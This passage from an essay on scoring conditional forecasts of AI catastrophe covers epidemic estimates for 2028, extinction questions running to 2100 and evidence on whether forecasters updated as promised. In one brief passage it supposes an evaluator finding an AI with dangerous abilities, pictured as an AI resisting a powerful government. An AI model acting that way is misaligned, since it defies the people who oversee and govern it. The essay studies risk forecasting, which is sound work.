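The outcome concerns 2028, so the absence of such an epidemic in 2025 or 2026 doesn't count for or against it. Even 2028 will probably reveal very little. Compare the 1.5% with the estimate of someone who thinks the new capability makes no difference and stays at 0.3%. If 2028 passes quietly, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that result is

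(1 − 0.015) / (1 − 0.003) = 0.985 / 0.997 = 0.988

After one year without an epidemic, a reader who initially found the two estimates equally credible would give the 1.5% estimate a 49.7% chance of being the better one. The evidence would favor the lower estimate by 20 to 1 only after about 247 such years, assuming the risk stayed constant. An epidemic would favor the higher estimate by 5 to 1, but even if that estimate is right, there is a 98.5% chance that none occurs in a given year.

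Safeguards could make the result even harder to interpret. In another scenario, where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies added protections against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. If governments and companies adopt such measures before 2028, almost everyone will have expected a quiet year.

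This condition was nevertheless a good signpost by the experts' own estimates. If one expert held both median estimates and gave the condition a 10% chance, learning whether it occurred should remove about 7.5% of that expert's uncertainty about an epidemic. The corresponding figure for the evaluator's finding was 1.35% for the median concerned participant. An indicator can be informative because people expect it to change their minds, even if events will rarely show whether they were right to change them.

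The same numbers limit how likely the expert could have thought the condition was. The overall risk includes the cases in which the condition occurs, so it must be at least P(X) × 1.5%. An overall risk of 0.3% therefore means P(X) was at most 20%. An expert who thought the capability was likely to arrive on time should have started with a higher overall estimate.

### A series that runs to 2100

Metaculus hosts a series of questions based on the conditional-trees study. The final question runs to 2100, the deadline that McCaslin and colleagues used for extinction caused by AI. The indicators have earlier deadlines, such as 2030 and 2050. A grader can score forecasts of whether the indicators occur once those deadlines pass, but must wait until 2100 to score forecasts of what they imply about extinction.

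Only one of the superforecasters' 16 combinations of results for four indicators can happen, so voiding will cancel 15 of each person's 16 estimates. If none of the four indicators occurs, the remaining estimate will be roughly 0.3%. If humanity is still here in 2100, that estimate will get a Brier score of about 0.000009, and an estimate of 1% will get 0.0001.

Extinction also creates an incentive problem that no choice of condition can fix. Nobody will be there to score a forecaster who correctly predicted it. If p is the chance of extinction that a forecaster believes and q is the chance they report, the expected Brier score is

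(1 − p) × q²

This is lowest when q is zero, whatever p is, so a forecaster who cared only about their score would report no risk. The problem is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma, in which graders look only at cases where disaster struck. It also affects the adversarial collaboration, whose definition of catastrophe includes a collapse that lasts a million years. Graders of such questions have to rely on the nearer indicators and other forecasters' judgments.

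### The grades side by side

These are the results of applying the main rules in December 2026:

| | Evaluator's finding, from the adversarial collaboration | AI matches top virologists, from the 2025 biological-risk study | Metaculus conditional-trees series |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Pending until a finding or the end of 2030 | Condition met by April 2025, outcome due in 2028 | Final question pending until 2100 |
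| Voiding | No grade yet. If no finding comes, the "if yes" forecasts are void | Not void, so the 1.5% counts after 2028 | Unmet conditions void the forecasts that depend on them |
| Joint scoring | Without a finding, 0.0625 for the concerned group's 25% and 0.0001 for the skeptics' 1%. With one, 0.56 and 0.98 | Poor scores for expecting the capability too late, and none yet for the epidemic | A score for each indicator at its deadline, with the rest left until 2100 |
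| Value of information, as a share of the maximum | 1.35% for the median concerned participant, 0.90% for the median skeptic | About 7.5%, if the condition had a 10% chance | 6.3% for the best question in the underlying study |
| Provisional scoring | None, because participants gave no probabilities for earlier dates | Unnecessary for the condition, and too early for the epidemic | Possible for indicators if forecasters gave a probability for each date |

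The Brier scores for the evaluator's finding cover only the condition. A full joint score would add one for catastrophe in 2100.

The participants in the concerned group never said that their 25% risk was spread evenly over the period from May 2023 to the end of 2030, and many people who worry about AI expect progress to speed up. If a grader assumed an even spread to fill the gap in provisional scoring, the chance of a finding by now would be about 13%. The penalty if none had come would be 0.016, but it would be for the grader's assumption and not for a forecast the group had made.

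### Promises to update

An answer such as "1% if the evaluator makes the finding" makes two claims. The first is that catastrophe will follow in 1% of such cases, which nobody can test until 2100. The second is that the forecaster will raise their current estimate of 0.1% to 1% on learning of the finding, which a grader can check by asking for a new estimate as soon as the crux resolves.

The simplest measure is the share of the promised change that the forecaster actually makes:

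share kept = (new estimate − old estimate) / (promised estimate − old estimate)

Suppose the skeptic reports 0.3% after the finding. By this formula, the skeptic has made 22% of the promised change. But the skeptic promised to multiply the estimate by ten, and tripling it is 48% of that change on a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic measure suits very small probabilities better, since going from 0.1% to 0.3% is a bigger change of mind than going from 25% to 25.2%. The grader should choose the measure before the result comes in.

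Without numbers, people can be vague about whether they changed their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations described some change in belief, 24% described none, and about 41% gave answers that amounted to "it was complicated". Some of those answers were reasonable, because an experiment may show when each of two theories holds. But a grader can't tell a subtle conclusion from an evasive one unless the scholars said beforehand what each result would mean.

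Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, propose that rival schools negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets" on the issues that divide them. Scorecards would give the schools a reason to honor the bets. A person who fails to honor one has a recorded number to explain, unlike someone who says "I was almost right" after the event.

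### Did forecasters move as they said they would?

The biological-risk study allows a rough check. If its participants meant what they said, the median expert should have raised their estimate to about 1.5% once AI had matched the virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Planning for the survey began in August 2025, months after o3's result. Its median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage but killed fewer than 100,000 people.

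This is a reason to be cautious about the 1.5%. People may overestimate how much a hypothetical result would worry them, then find the real one less impressive when they see its limitations. But this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update as they had predicted, because the two surveys may have had different participants. The later group may also have known of reassuring evidence, or may not have heard about o3. The institute could investigate by asking the original 68 participants for their estimates again.

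Parry and colleagues did go back to the same people after a different result. The nonprofit Active Site had randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with the internet alone or with AI models as well. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed all three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Their estimates of the risk in 2028 changed as follows:

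| Change after the trial results | Forecasters |
|---|---|
| Lower | 26 |
| The same | 30 |
| Higher | 9 |

The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A drop is what one would expect after AI proved less helpful than most had thought, but these counts can't show which forecasters updated as they had said they would. Leaving a forecast unchanged could be right for someone who had expected AI to be useless, but would be harder to justify for someone who had expected 40% of the AI group to succeed. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, so some may have moved toward the group rather than in response to the trial.

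The forecasters also said how they would respond to a repeat of the trial with newer models in 2026. If 25% of the novices with AI succeeded and 5% of the others did, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. But they expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026. Most of them were therefore predicting their response to a result they thought unlikely, so, like Ben, they have a weak incentive to be careful. If nobody repeats the trial, the grader will have to void this promise too.

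### What a kept promise is worth

A skeptic who says that no result would move them from 0.1% can get a perfect grade for updating as promised by repeating 0.1% every time. The median skeptic's answers gave 13 of the 37 questions in the adversarial collaboration a value of information of zero. Those answers may have been sensible, since many of the questions had little to do with extinction. But the grader should record both how large a change each person promised and how much of it they made, and should score accuracy separately.

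A promised update can also be too small to check. If no evaluator makes the finding by the end of 2030, the concerned group's median should fall from 25% to about 23%. But that median fell five points during the eight-week project. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Over seven years, similar news could easily hide a two-point change.

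For the same reason, a forecaster can miss the promised number without doing anything wrong. Suppose Yael hears of a finding in 2029, just after researchers have made a breakthrough in controlling AI. Her estimate might stay at 22.9% instead of rising to 30.5%. The grader could ask what she would have said without the breakthrough, but she could answer in a way that makes any change look like the one she promised. A better method is to ask her for a new estimate shortly before the crux resolves and another shortly after, because less else will have happened in between.

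The strength of the result matters too. A skeptic called James pointed out that the answer to whether models have the three abilities might be "Yes, but only barely." Rosenberg and colleagues warn that skeptics may picture a result that only technically meets the criteria, while concerned participants picture an AI resisting a powerful government. Each group would then be promising to respond to a different event. Forecasters can avoid this by giving separate numbers for a marginal result and a dramatic one, as Farah did with her ladder.

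*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measures changes of belief without asking anyone to promise them. They had eight AI models write cruxes for 293 questions on Polymarket, each due to resolve within a 30-day window. They compared the average market price in the 24 hours before a crux resolved with the average in the 24 hours after. The strongest models they tested only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times, although stronger models have since appeared.

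As in all if-then grading, graders see how the price responds to what happened but never how it would have responded to the opposite. Averaging over many cruxes solves this problem for judging a large set of signposts, or the person or model who wrote them, but not for judging a single signpost. The moderate indicator has a value of 0.154 if it fires and 0.017 if it doesn't, and a grader who sees one such indicator records only one of those numbers. Over many like it, a fifth will fire, and the average will approach the value of information, about 0.044.

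The 24-hour comparison also works better for indicators that fire than for those that don't. A finding can move a price within minutes, but when an indicator doesn't fire, the price usually moves a little each day as the deadline approaches. By the last day, traders have already allowed for nearly all of the effect, so the price may barely change that day even if the indicator's absence has halved their estimate of the risk. To check how a forecaster promised to update if the indicator didn't fire, the grader has to compare the forecaster's estimates at the start of the period and at the deadline, and accept that other news will have affected the later one.
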